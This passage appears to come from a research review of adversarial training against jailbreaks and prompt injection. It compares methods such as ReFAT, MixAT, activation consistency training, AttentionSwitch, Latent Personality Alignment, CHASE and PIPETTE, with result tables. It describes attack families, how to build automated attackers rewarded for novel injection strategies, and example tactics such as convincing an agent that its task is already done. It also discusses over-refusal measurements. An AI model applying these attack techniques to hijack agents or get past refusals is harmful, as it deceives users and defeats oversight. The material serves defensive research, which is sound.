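ReFAT did best against three of the four jailbreaks and took little more compute than ordinary refusal training. It also kept most of the model's usefulness, helped by 150 other XSTest prompts in its training data. Results on Llama-3-8B were more mixed, with Targeted LAT better against GCG (9.1% versus 13.3%) and ReFAT better against PAIR (11.5% versus 20.7%).

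ReFAT did not train on any of the four jailbreaks, but Yu and colleagues had studied all four before choosing the perturbation, so the jailbreaks would not count as withheld under the strict "knowledge set" rule in *MultiRobustBench*. Some GCG strings still worked by pushing the model into Italian or very colloquial English, probably because the requests used to find the refusal direction were mostly in standard English.

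### Fail-closed alignment

A model trained with one direction removed may come to depend on another. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeat the process to build up several independent ways of refusing. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, remove it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse anyway. For example, if the first two directions are the first two axes, an activation of (3, 2, 1) becomes (0, 0, 1), and the model has to refuse using only the third number. The training also keeps the model close to the original on harmless requests.

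The comparison covers five models and six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, handwritten jailbreaks, PAP and FlipAttack, which reorders the words of a request. None of the attacks appeared in training. The table averages the results over the five models. DeepRefusal, like ReFAT, removes a single direction. The refusal training in this comparison teaches models to recover after starting a harmful reply.

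| Defence | All attacks, % | PAIR, % | XSTest answered, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 23.9 | 92.4 | 6.6 |
| Refusal training | 11.1 | 12.1 | 58.8 | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5 | 17.7 | 46.4 | 5.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 10.9 | 59.6 | 5.8 |
| Targeted LAT | 2.1 | 9.3 | 61.2 | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6 | 2.3 | 79.6 | 6.3 |

The overall advantage over LAT is small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The gains against PAIR and in usefulness are clearer. The XSTest comparison probably favours the fail-closed method, because its training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, while CAT and LAT normally use general conversations. Coalson and Hong left out ReFAT because they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

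The averages also obscure how poorly the fail-closed version of Gemma2-9B resisted FlipAttack, which succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for CAT and zero for LAT. The model may have failed to recognise the requests as harmful, in which case having several ways of refusing would not help.

Results on Llama-3-8B are good evidence that the method builds some redundancy. Removing all ten directions raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%, compared with 97% in a variant that removed just the latest direction in each round. However, the last five directions were barely active on harmful requests, so it is unclear how the model refuses without the first five. The tests used standard versions of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which adjusted their prompts to each defended model but were not redesigned to defeat this defence.

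### Are continuous perturbations enough?

*MixAT* tests this directly by adding known jailbreaks to continuous training. It rewords training requests using persuasive rewordings from PAP, then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded text. The rewording reaches a different part of the input space, and the perturbation covers the area around it. In the standard version, half of the training batches start from these rewordings and half from plain requests.

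The ablation on Zephyr-7B separates the effects of the two ingredients. The attack columns give success rates in per cent. "Any attack" is the share of harmful requests for which the plain request or at least one attack succeeded, counting AutoDAN, which the table omits. It is the attack-success counterpart of union accuracy, so lower is better.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Handwritten | Any attack | XSTest answered |
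|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Continuous only | 47.5 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 75.0 | 45.6 |
| Rewordings only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Both, separately | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

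Continuous training alone protected well against GCG and handwritten jailbreaks but poorly against fluent rewording, and training on rewordings alone had roughly the opposite effect. Each left an "any attack" rate of at least 75%. MixAT, which combines the two, cut this rate to between 5% and 22.5%, depending on the proportion of rewordings. The proportion is not critical, since even 10% rewordings brought the rate down to 22.5%.

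MixAT's training included PAP, so the 0% for PAP is not evidence of generalisation. PAIR and TAP were not included, but they also produce fluent prompts and may have a lot in common with PAP. GCG is the harder test of transfer from the rewordings, and MixAT did no better on it than continuous training alone. The results therefore suggest that adding a known, low-compute attack can fill a particular gap in agnostic training, but not that it improves robustness to all attacks.

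The table covers only 40 harmful requests, so each one is worth 2.5 percentage points, but the gap between CAT and MixAT is too large to be noise. In three runs of the attacks against the released CAT model, the "any attack" rate ranged from 40% to 70%, compared with 12.5% to 17.5% for MixAT. On a larger set of 240 requests, without GCG, the rates were 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. The gap was also large on Qwen2.5-32B, at 82.5% for CAT and 7.5% for MixAT.

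MixAT hardly changed Zephyr's MMLU score, but lowered its MT-Bench score from 61.4 to 54.3 out of 100. XSTest results varied widely with the random seed. Models from three otherwise identical training runs answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless prompts, and the Qwen2.5-32B version answered 47.2%. Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG strings to MixAT raised the cost to about $80.

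### Training the internal response to known jailbreaks

Activation consistency training (ACT) also uses known jailbreaks, but teaches the model to process them as if they were plain requests. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), gave each model about 100 harmful requests, each paired with a PAIR-style rewording that had worked. They then trained it to minimise

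$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{jailbreak}})[\ell,t]-h_0(x_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\right\rVert_2^2$$

where h_θ gives the activations of the trained model and h₀ those of the original one, at layer ℓ and token t. The sum covers only the last few tokens before the model begins to answer, usually about six, which are the same in both prompts. If the activations there are (2, 1) for the plain request and (−1, 1) for the jailbreak, the loss is 9. Training removes the difference, so the model should refuse the jailbreak if it would have refused the plain request. A second loss keeps its activations on harmless prompts close to the original ones.

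Shah and colleagues compared ACT with a method that trains the model to reproduce its original answers, including all of its reasoning. They tested both on held-out requests, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model. The attacker succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all five undefended models, including Qwen3-8B. With ACT, its success rate fell to almost zero on three of them, and the other method was less reliable. However, the attacker learned from PAIR-style examples, so it started close to the training attacks. The test shows robustness to new requests and to an adaptive attacker, but is weaker evidence about unrelated attack families.

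In another test, further from the training data, Shah and colleagues took reasoning that had led an undefended model to comply and inserted it into the defended model's reasoning. ACT models continued to refuse, while models trained on full answers often complied. ACT scored a few points below the undefended models on MMLU. It was less dependable against prompt injection, and an adaptive attacker defeated it on Gemma-4-E4B.

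ACT's protection seems to lie largely along one direction in the activations. Subtracting that direction from the trained Qwen3-8B made it comply with most jailbreaks again. An attacker who can only send prompts cannot do this directly, but ACT may still have the single point of failure that Coalson and Hong try to remove.

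## Training with no attack examples

Most methods in the previous section left jailbreaks out of training but perturbed the model's activations to imitate their effect. AttentionSwitch (2026) can learn from plainly worded harmful requests alone, without perturbations. Latent Personality Alignment (LPA, 2026) keeps the perturbations but replaces the harmful requests with statements about personality. In this section, generalisation means robustness to attack types left out of training, except in one test of LPA that uses new harmful requests.

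### How AttentionSwitch works

The layers of a language model contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. AttentionSwitch leaves the model's weights unchanged and makes the output of some heads stronger or weaker while the model reads the prompt. At each token, the output o of a chosen head becomes αo, where

$$\alpha = \exp\left[\ln 5 \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{q^{\top}w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

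Here q is the head's query, rescaled to a standard size. The query is a list of d numbers that determines which earlier tokens the head draws on. Each head has its own w and b, which are learned in training. The factor α lies between 1/5 and 5, and it changes the size of the head's output but not its direction. If the expression inside the tanh is 0.5, α is about 2.1 and an output of (3, 4) becomes (6.3, 8.4). If it is −0.5, α is about 0.48 and the same output becomes (1.4, 1.9). Because α depends on q, the same head can be stronger for one prompt and weaker for another.

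Obidov and colleagues scale 20% of the heads and choose them in three stages. They first train the scaling for every head. Next they give each head a score, add random noise to the scores at each step, and scale only the top 20%. The noise varies which heads are scaled together while training adjusts both the scores and the scaling. Finally, they fix the 20% of heads with the highest scores and train only their scaling.

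The main measure is the attack rejection rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. Choosing the heads before learning the scaling lowered this rate from 96.58% to 92.65%, and using the same factor for every prompt lowered it to 82.87%.

The training data pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal based on the undefended model's refusals, and each ordinary prompt with the undefended model's answer. The procedure does not search for inputs or activations that raise the loss, so AttentionSwitch is not adversarial training in the usual sense. It is relevant because Obidov and colleagues varied the attack examples and kept everything else the same.

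### Changing only the harmful training examples

The standard version trains on 15 ordinary prompts and 15 harmful ones. The harmful prompts are five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five requests with GCG strings. Obidov and colleagues also trained three versions that each took all 15 harmful prompts from one of these groups. They tested each version on five chat models, using 235 harmful prompts for each of nine types: the three training types, PAIR and five string-optimising attacks other than GCG.

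The table gives averages over the five models, in per cent. All columns except the last two show attack rejection rates.

| Harmful training examples | Plain | Human-written | GCG | Five other optimisers | PAIR | All nine | Ordinary requests answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.4 | 57.2 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 48.9 | 71.21 | 99.08 | 8.64 |
| Plain only | 99.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
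| Human-written only | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| GCG only | 99.1 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
| All three | 99.7 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 92.3 | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

Training on plain requests alone, with no jailbreaks, gave a rejection rate within 0.14 points of training on all three types together, and the models answered slightly more of the ordinary requests. But training on human-written jailbreaks alone gave the highest rejection rate on all five models. Models trained this way let through 1.7% of attacks, compared with 3.6% for those trained on plain requests alone.

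The overall average includes attacks that some versions had trained on, so it is fairer to compare the versions on the six attacks that were new to all of them (PAIR and the five other optimisers). The plain version had the lowest average rejection rate on these six, though by a small margin. It rejected 96.4%, compared with 97.2% for the mixed version, 97.3% for the version trained on GCG and 98.1% for the version trained on human-written jailbreaks.

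Even these six attacks are not equally new to each version. The five optimisers work much like GCG, so they are an easy test for a model trained on GCG strings. Human-written jailbreaks and PAIR are harder tests, and training on GCG strings protected against them slightly less than training on plain requests did. Training on human-written jailbreaks transferred better, protecting more than plain requests did against GCG and the other optimisers, whose strings look nothing like the training prompts.

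The plain and mixed versions nearly tied partly because the mixed one did poorly on human-written jailbreaks, a type it had trained on. It rejected 72.77% of them on DeepSeek and 74.04% on OpenChat, while the plain version rejected 93.19% and 85.11%. Five examples of each type were probably too few. With 120 training examples in total, the mixed version rejected 98.72% of these jailbreaks on DeepSeek and 94.47% on OpenChat, and its overall average rose to 99.05%. Obidov and colleagues did not test the plain version with 120 examples, so the near-tie might not hold with more data.

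Differences of one or two points are also hard to interpret because the language model that judged the replies disagreed with a human annotator on 3.9% of harmful prompts. Obidov and colleagues tuned the method's settings on a small set that included human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings, so under the strict rule in *MultiRobustBench*, these two attacks were not fully withheld from the plain version.

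The fixed GCG and PAIR prompts also seem to come from attacks on the undefended models, since those models have identical rejection rates in the fixed and adaptive tests. When the attacks targeted the plain version directly, its average rejection rate fell from 95.6% to 88.9% for GCG and from 93.8% to 81.5% for PAIR. On Llama 3.1, the defence raised rejection of adaptive PAIR only from 71.5% to 78.3%. Obidov and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks on the versions trained on jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether training on known attacks would have helped more against adaptive ones.

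A model can also have a high rejection rate because it fails to answer most requests, including harmless ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 mixed examples, models rejected 96.14% of attacks, almost as many as with AttentionSwitch, but answered only 24.64% of ordinary requests.

### Training on personality statements

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses neither jailbreaks nor harmful requests in training. Instead, it uses 66 short statements from a public collection of personality-test items. The model learns to agree with the 45 that express conscientiousness, agreeableness or emotional stability, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the 21 that express malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up.

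Le and colleagues view a language model as a mixture of characters. In this view, ordinary fine-tuning makes a helpful character more likely, but an attacker can still bring out another one. They try to make the helpful character harder for an attacker to replace, and expect this to make the model refuse harmful requests.

Each training step resembles one in targeted LAT. For the statement "I choose words with care", the adversary searches for a change in activations that makes the model disagree. Training then updates the model to agree despite that change. The whole process took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 minutes for LAT and 5 to 11 hours for CAT.

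The next table gives attack success rates in per cent. LPA-overfit is a version tuned for robustness at a greater cost to usefulness.

| Model | Plain request | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 17 | 27 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 26 |
| Llama 3, LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3, CAT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 26 | 19 |
| Llama 3, LPA | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
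| Llama 3, LPA-overfit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2, no defence | 3 | 40 | 7 | 17 | 15 | 21 |
| Llama 2, LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 2, CAT | 9 | 16 | 5 | 14 | 37 | 34 |
| Llama 2, LPA | 3 | 34 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 20 |
| Llama 2, LPA-overfit | 0 | 16 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 15 |

These are the usefulness scores for the same models. The clean score, from 0 to 1, measures performance on harmless prompts from HarmBench. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

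| Model | Clean score | MMLU, % | GSM8K, % | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.99 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 7.94 |
| Llama 3, LAT | 0.92 | 61.3 | 45.8 | 7.63 |
| Llama 3, CAT | 0.92 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 6.86 |
| Llama 3, LPA | 0.99 | 61.4 | 73.7 | 7.34 |
| Llama 3, LPA-overfit | 0.88 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 4.67 |
| Llama 2, no defence | 0.78 | 46.4 | 24.4 | 6.32 |
| Llama 2, LAT | 0.13 | 43.8 | 7.7 | 1.89 |
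| Llama 2, CAT | 0.67 | 45.4 | 22.4 | 5.55 |
| Llama 2, LPA | 0.79 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 6.18 |
| Llama 2, LPA-overfit | 0.60 | 46.3 | 23.7 | 6.06 |

On Llama 3, LPA was almost as robust as LAT and kept far more of the model's mathematical ability. Le and colleagues report that LPA reduced performance by at most 0.9%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.94 to 7.34, a drop of about 8%, which is larger than LAT's.

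LPA did much less for Llama 2. It cut GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34% and TAP's from 21% to 20%. LPA-overfit lowered GCG's success rate to 16%, but the clean score dropped from 0.78 to 0.60.

LAT stopped nearly every attack on Llama 2, but the model's clean score of 0.13 suggests that it had stopped giving useful answers to most prompts. This is hard to reconcile with *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, where the LAT version of Llama 2 complied with 96.2% of harmless requests and the undefended model with 97.6%. The two studies used different prompts and probably different measures, but the gap is so wide that the 0.13 may be due to Le and colleagues' set-up rather than a general effect of LAT.

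The final LPA models came from a large search over settings. The standard version is the model with the lowest attack success rate among those that lost at most 2% on MMLU. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of attacks for this choice, so the models may have been selected using the attacks in the table, even though none of those attacks appeared in training.

### Does LPA generalise better?

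Le and colleagues claim that training on personality generalises better than training on specific harmful behaviour. Their main evidence is that Llama 3 with LPA responded wrongly to an average of 2.6% of requests across six further collections of harmful requests, compared with 6.9% for the undefended model. This test covers new requests rather than new attack types, and it does not include LAT or CAT. Ordinary refusal training might also have improved on the undefended model.

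The attack results include the other methods, but they don't support the claim against LAT. LAT and CAT trained on plain harmful requests, so only the five jailbreaks in the table were new to all three methods. LAT matched or beat standard LPA on all five, for both models. LPA clearly outperformed CAT on Llama 3, where PAIR succeeded 3% of the time against LPA and 26% against CAT.

LPA also refused 97.3% of a hard set of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 99.6% for LAT. Both models refused almost the whole set, though Le and colleagues describe LPA's lower rate as better calibration. They give no figure for the undefended model. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the set, reported refusal rates of 69.3% for Llama 3 8B and 87.4% for Llama 2 7B. The test conditions may have differed, but LPA seems to have made over-refusal considerably worse.

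To check whether the content of the statements matters, Le and colleagues trained Llama 3 to give the opposite answers, agreeing with the bad traits and disagreeing with the good ones. TAP's success rate rose to 38%, compared with 26% for the undefended model and 6% for LPA. Relative to the undefended model, AutoDAN rose only from 12% to 14% and AutoPrompt from 18% to 19%, while GCG fell from 27% to 20%. The correct answers clearly mattered for LPA's protection, but training on the reversed ones made the model substantially more vulnerable only to TAP.

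Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, followed up this result in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained Qwen3-8B with reversed answers, with randomly shuffled answers, and with unrelated traits such as artistic interests. With enough training, plain harmful requests succeeded at most 5% of the time in every case, but standard LPA kept at least 19% more of its score on a short version of MMLU than these variants did. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that good character has carried over to harmful requests, because training on unrelated or even reversed statements can also produce it while reducing the model's abilities.

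In this follow-up, the standard version uses only negative statements, such as "I insult people", so the correct answer is always "I do not agree with this statement". The model could have learned to reject whatever it reads. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with the same harmless prompts. The undefended model refused 53%, LPA 66% and LAT 99%. LPA increased refusals much less than LAT did, at a similarly low attack success rate.

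The training instructions in both studies also allow the model to refuse and give it a phrase for doing so. When Merzouk and colleagues removed that sentence, plain harmful requests still succeeded only 4% of the time, so it does not explain the effect. The training text does refer to harm in places. Some statements describe mistreating people, such as "I take advantage of others", and the settings for LPA-overfit on Llama 2 include a system prompt that warns against dangerous and illegal content.

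### What earlier safety training contributed

All the models in these experiments were chat models that already refused some harmful requests. LPA never shows the model such a request, so the model must already be able to recognise one. AttentionSwitch also depends on existing behaviour, since it can only strengthen or weaken what the undefended models' attention heads produce. It takes its refusals from those models, which rejected 90.4% of plain harmful requests.

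*HARC* (2026) may help explain why plain requests might be enough for such models. It found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions in their activations, and it proposes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is still present. If so, training on plain requests could strengthen the link between harmfulness and refusal, and that link might hold when a jailbreak surrounds the request. Obidov and colleagues did not measure these directions, so this remains a hypothesis about AttentionSwitch.

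Training on plain requests helped much less when the model had no earlier refusal training. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on different kinds of safety data, together with general conversations from which the researchers had removed refusals. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. "Do Anything Now" prompts are human-written jailbreaks from a separate source.

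| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | WildTeaming jailbreaks | "Do Anything Now" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 |
| Both | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 |

Each kind of data included both harmful and harmless prompts. Training on plain prompts almost eliminated compliance with plain harmful requests, but more than half of the WildTeaming jailbreaks still worked. Training on jailbreak data cut that share to 1.7%, but this is weak evidence of generalisation because the same process had produced the training and test jailbreaks. The "Do Anything Now" prompts are a better test, and jailbreak data helped far more than plain prompts on those too.

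This contrast with AttentionSwitch is consistent with the idea that earlier safety training accounts for much of AttentionSwitch's result, but does not prove it, because the two studies also used different methods, amounts of data and test prompts. Running AttentionSwitch's comparison on a model without refusal training would separate these explanations.

LPA can help a model that complies with most harmful requests. Merzouk and colleagues tested it on Mistral-7B, which has much weaker safety training than Qwen3 or Llama 3. Before LPA, plain harmful requests succeeded 79% of the time and the five jailbreaks between 68% and 81%. Eight training steps cut the jailbreak success rates to 3% for GCG, 1% for AutoDAN and AutoPrompt, 25% for PAIR and 17% for TAP. The MMLU score did not change, but the score on Lambada, a word-prediction test, fell from 68% to 59%.

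However, plain requests still succeeded 33% of the time, about ten times as often as requests with GCG strings. An attacker could do better by leaving the string out, so the low GCG figure makes the model look much safer than it is. Strong safety training does not guarantee a large benefit from LPA either. Plain requests to Llama 2 succeeded only 3% of the time before LPA, yet LPA gave the model little extra protection against jailbreaks.

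## Training against attacks that an automated attacker invents

Developers can train one model to attack another, collect the attacks that work, and train the second model to resist them. The second model trains on real attacks, but nobody chooses their types in advance. Generalisation here again means robustness to attack types left out of training.

An automated attacker may rediscover attack types that developers later use as tests, so training against it is not strictly attack-agnostic. If the defender does resist withheld attacks, the reason could be that its training wasn't tied to named types, or that the invented attacks were varied, which a developer could also achieve with a long list of known attacks.

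### The attacker-defender loop

A typical loop has five steps:

1. The attacker model receives a harmful request, or a task to hide in an agent's data, and writes several candidate attacks.
2. The target model responds to each one.
3. A judge model or a program scores the results.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to write candidates like the successful ones.
5. Developers train the defender on the attacks that worked, and may then repeat the loop against the stronger defender.

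Most of the systems in this section use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares candidates written for the same request. If candidate i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight candidates earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

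### How CHASE trains its two models

Markasserithodi and colleagues gave CHASE's attacker no jailbreak templates or examples. Its instructions ask only for a rewritten request that keeps the original intent. The attacker's reward is

$$R = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2} \times I$$

Here r is 1 if the target refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and s, c and I are ratings from 0 to 1 of how specific the reply is, how convincing it is, and how well it serves the original harmful request.

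Multiplying by I stops the attacker from earning high rewards with harmless rewrites. Suppose a harmless rewrite scores 0.9 on the first part and 0.1 on I, while a real jailbreak scores 0.5 on both. Averaging the two parts would give both rewrites 0.5, but multiplying them gives the harmless rewrite 0.09 and the jailbreak 0.25.

Markasserithodi and colleagues first trained the defender, Llama-3.1-8B, with GRPO on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 of the attacker's successful rewrites. Refusals received a reward of at least 0.55 and compliance received zero. The model nearly always refused the plain requests and complied with the rewrites, so for most prompts its replies received similar rewards and provided little training signal. Its refusal rate on the rewrites still rose from 0% to 48%. They then sampled many replies to each rewrite, kept the best refusal, and fine-tuned the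 model on these refusals together with ordinary helpful answers. Where the model produced no refusal, another language model wrote one.

### CHASE against five withheld families

The next table gives average harm scores on the graded scale from the opening section, where lower is safer. Each collection supplied 100 harmful requests. The fourth column shows scores for a comparison defender trained on PAIR prompts.

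| Attack | Requests | No defence | Trained on PAIR | CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | BeaverTails | 0.629 | 0.080 | 0.451 |
| PAIR | JailbreakBench | 0.705 | 0.195 | 0.565 |
| TAP | BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.310 |
| TAP | JailbreakBench | 0.501 | 0.434 | 0.229 |
| AutoDAN | BeaverTails | 0.618 | 0.539 | 0.304 |
| AutoDAN | JailbreakBench | 0.509 | 0.375 | 0.128 |
| PAP | BeaverTails | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.241 |
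| PAP | JailbreakBench | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.298 |
| Translation | BeaverTails | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Translation | JailbreakBench | 0.040 | 0.124 | 0.115 |
| Mean | | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |

CHASE cut the mean harm score by 43.2%. It roughly halved the scores for TAP, AutoDAN and PAP, with a larger reduction for AutoDAN on JailbreakBench.

PAIR's scores fell by only 28.3% and 19.9%. Markasserithodi and colleagues suggest the drop was small because PAIR revises its prompts after each refusal, while the defender trained on single prompts. That cannot be the whole explanation, since TAP also revises its prompts and its scores fell by about half. But the defender withstood every PAIR prompt in a set prepared in advance, so PAIR's ability to adapt does matter.

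The translation attack puts requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its JailbreakBench score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, which is still low, as refusals fell from 92% to 77%. The score rose similarly against the defender trained on PAIR, so the cause is probably the fine-tuning procedure rather than the invented attacks.

CHASE also made the model less useful. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with most of the loss in subjects that need reasoning, such as mathematics.

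### The comparison with one fixed family

To test whether the source of the attacks matters, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained another defender with the same base model, settings and two training stages, replacing only the attacker's rewrites with PAIR prompts. Against PAIR, this defender achieved a reduction of 87.3%, compared with 72.3% for CHASE's defender. Against TAP, AutoDAN and PAP, its reductions ranged from zero to 26.3%.

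The reported mean reductions, 28.6% for PAIR training and 43.2% for CHASE, understate the difference in transfer because the PAIR figure includes the attack family that the defender trained on. Over the four families that were new to both defenders, the mean reductions are 8.9% for PAIR training and 50.6% for CHASE.

This is good evidence that training on a single fixed attack family transfers poorly, but weaker evidence about why CHASE transfers better. Markasserithodi and colleagues did not measure how varied either set of attacks was or train a defender on several known families. CHASE's attacker also practised on the model being defended, so its attacks may have suited that model's particular weaknesses. All the results come from one model.

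Repeating the loop lowered the mean harm score further, to 0.162 after a second round and 0.115 after a third. PAIR remained the most harmful of the five attacks. Over the three rounds, the attacker's own success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but the average harm score of its attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.22, so it got past the defender more often but obtained less useful replies. Performance on MT-Bench may have dropped further as robustness improved, but there are no scores for the later rounds.

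### A larger collection and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automated attackers on prompt injection. The researchers first used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both of which train an attacker with GRPO. Each tool attacked an agent on 560 practice tasks. The researchers collected every injection that worked and trained the agent on them, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the agent to copy its own actions from clean runs.

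They tested the agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday work such as banking and travel booking, using three attacks that were absent from training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. TAP and a genetic search are adaptive attacks that rewrite their injections, making up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives each agent's highest hijack rate across the three attacks, as a percentage. It includes PIPETTE-Red, the attacker that He and colleagues built later.

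| Model | Attacker | Attacks collected | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 2,112 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

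PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of the practice tasks, about twice RL-Hammer's 33.39%, and collected more attacks from both models. But training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

Only one of those three gaps is large. The gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is eight of the 40 tasks (19 hijacked against 11), while the other two gaps are one task and two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks, so the rates describe known weak spots rather than typical use.

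PIPETTE-Red's collection was the largest on both models and gave the strongest defence in all four set-ups, so a larger collection is not harmful in itself. The results suggest only that the number of successful attacks is a poor predictor of their value as training data.

### Strategy collapse

He and colleagues think the older tools kept finding the same few strategies. GRPO gives an attacker as much reward for repeating a trick as for discovering one. An attacker that learns to persuade agents that the user's task is already finished, for example, can use that trick on task after task. Thousands of successful injections may then teach the defender to resist only a handful of strategies.

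Both tools encourage variety, but only in wording. PISmith encourages less predictable word choices, and RL-Hammer was also tested with rewards for injections with different text. RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker could earn such rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

The same problem occurs with other kinds of attack. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained attackers to write prompts that elicit toxic replies. Even with rewards for novelty, earlier methods produced either a small set of similar prompts or varied prompts that seldom worked. Their method trains the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the attacker should produce them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time, whereas ordinary reinforcement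 learning tends to produce only the first. Models trained to refuse the resulting prompts also resisted other attackers trained with reinforcement learning. This is fairly close transfer, because all the attackers were trained to elicit toxic replies.

A search strategy that succeeds more often can produce less varied attacks. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested two strategies against an agent, allowing each 529 attempts per scenario. One refined an injection already known to work well, and succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques in the paper's catalogue. The other tried every technique in turn, and succeeded in 42.9% of scenarios but used 31 techniques. A developer who chose between them by success rate would get the less varied training set.

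### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE-Red rewards the attacker for successful injections that earlier strategies do not explain. A language model first describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar lists. The method then looks for a small dictionary of strategies that can reproduce all the descriptions:

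$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\,\Gamma\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

Each column of X is a description, each column of D is a strategy, and Γ holds the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second makes each description use only a few strategies.

For a new injection, the method finds the dictionary entries that best reproduce its description. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully those entries explain the injection, and the method rescales the rating to a score E between 0 and 1. The coverage reward is

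$$r_{\text{cov}} = \begin{cases} 1 - E & \text{if the injection works} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

A successful injection rated 5 earns no coverage reward, even if its wording is new. One rated 2 has an E of 0.25 and earns a coverage reward of 0.75. The attacker also receives the ordinary reward for success. PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy.

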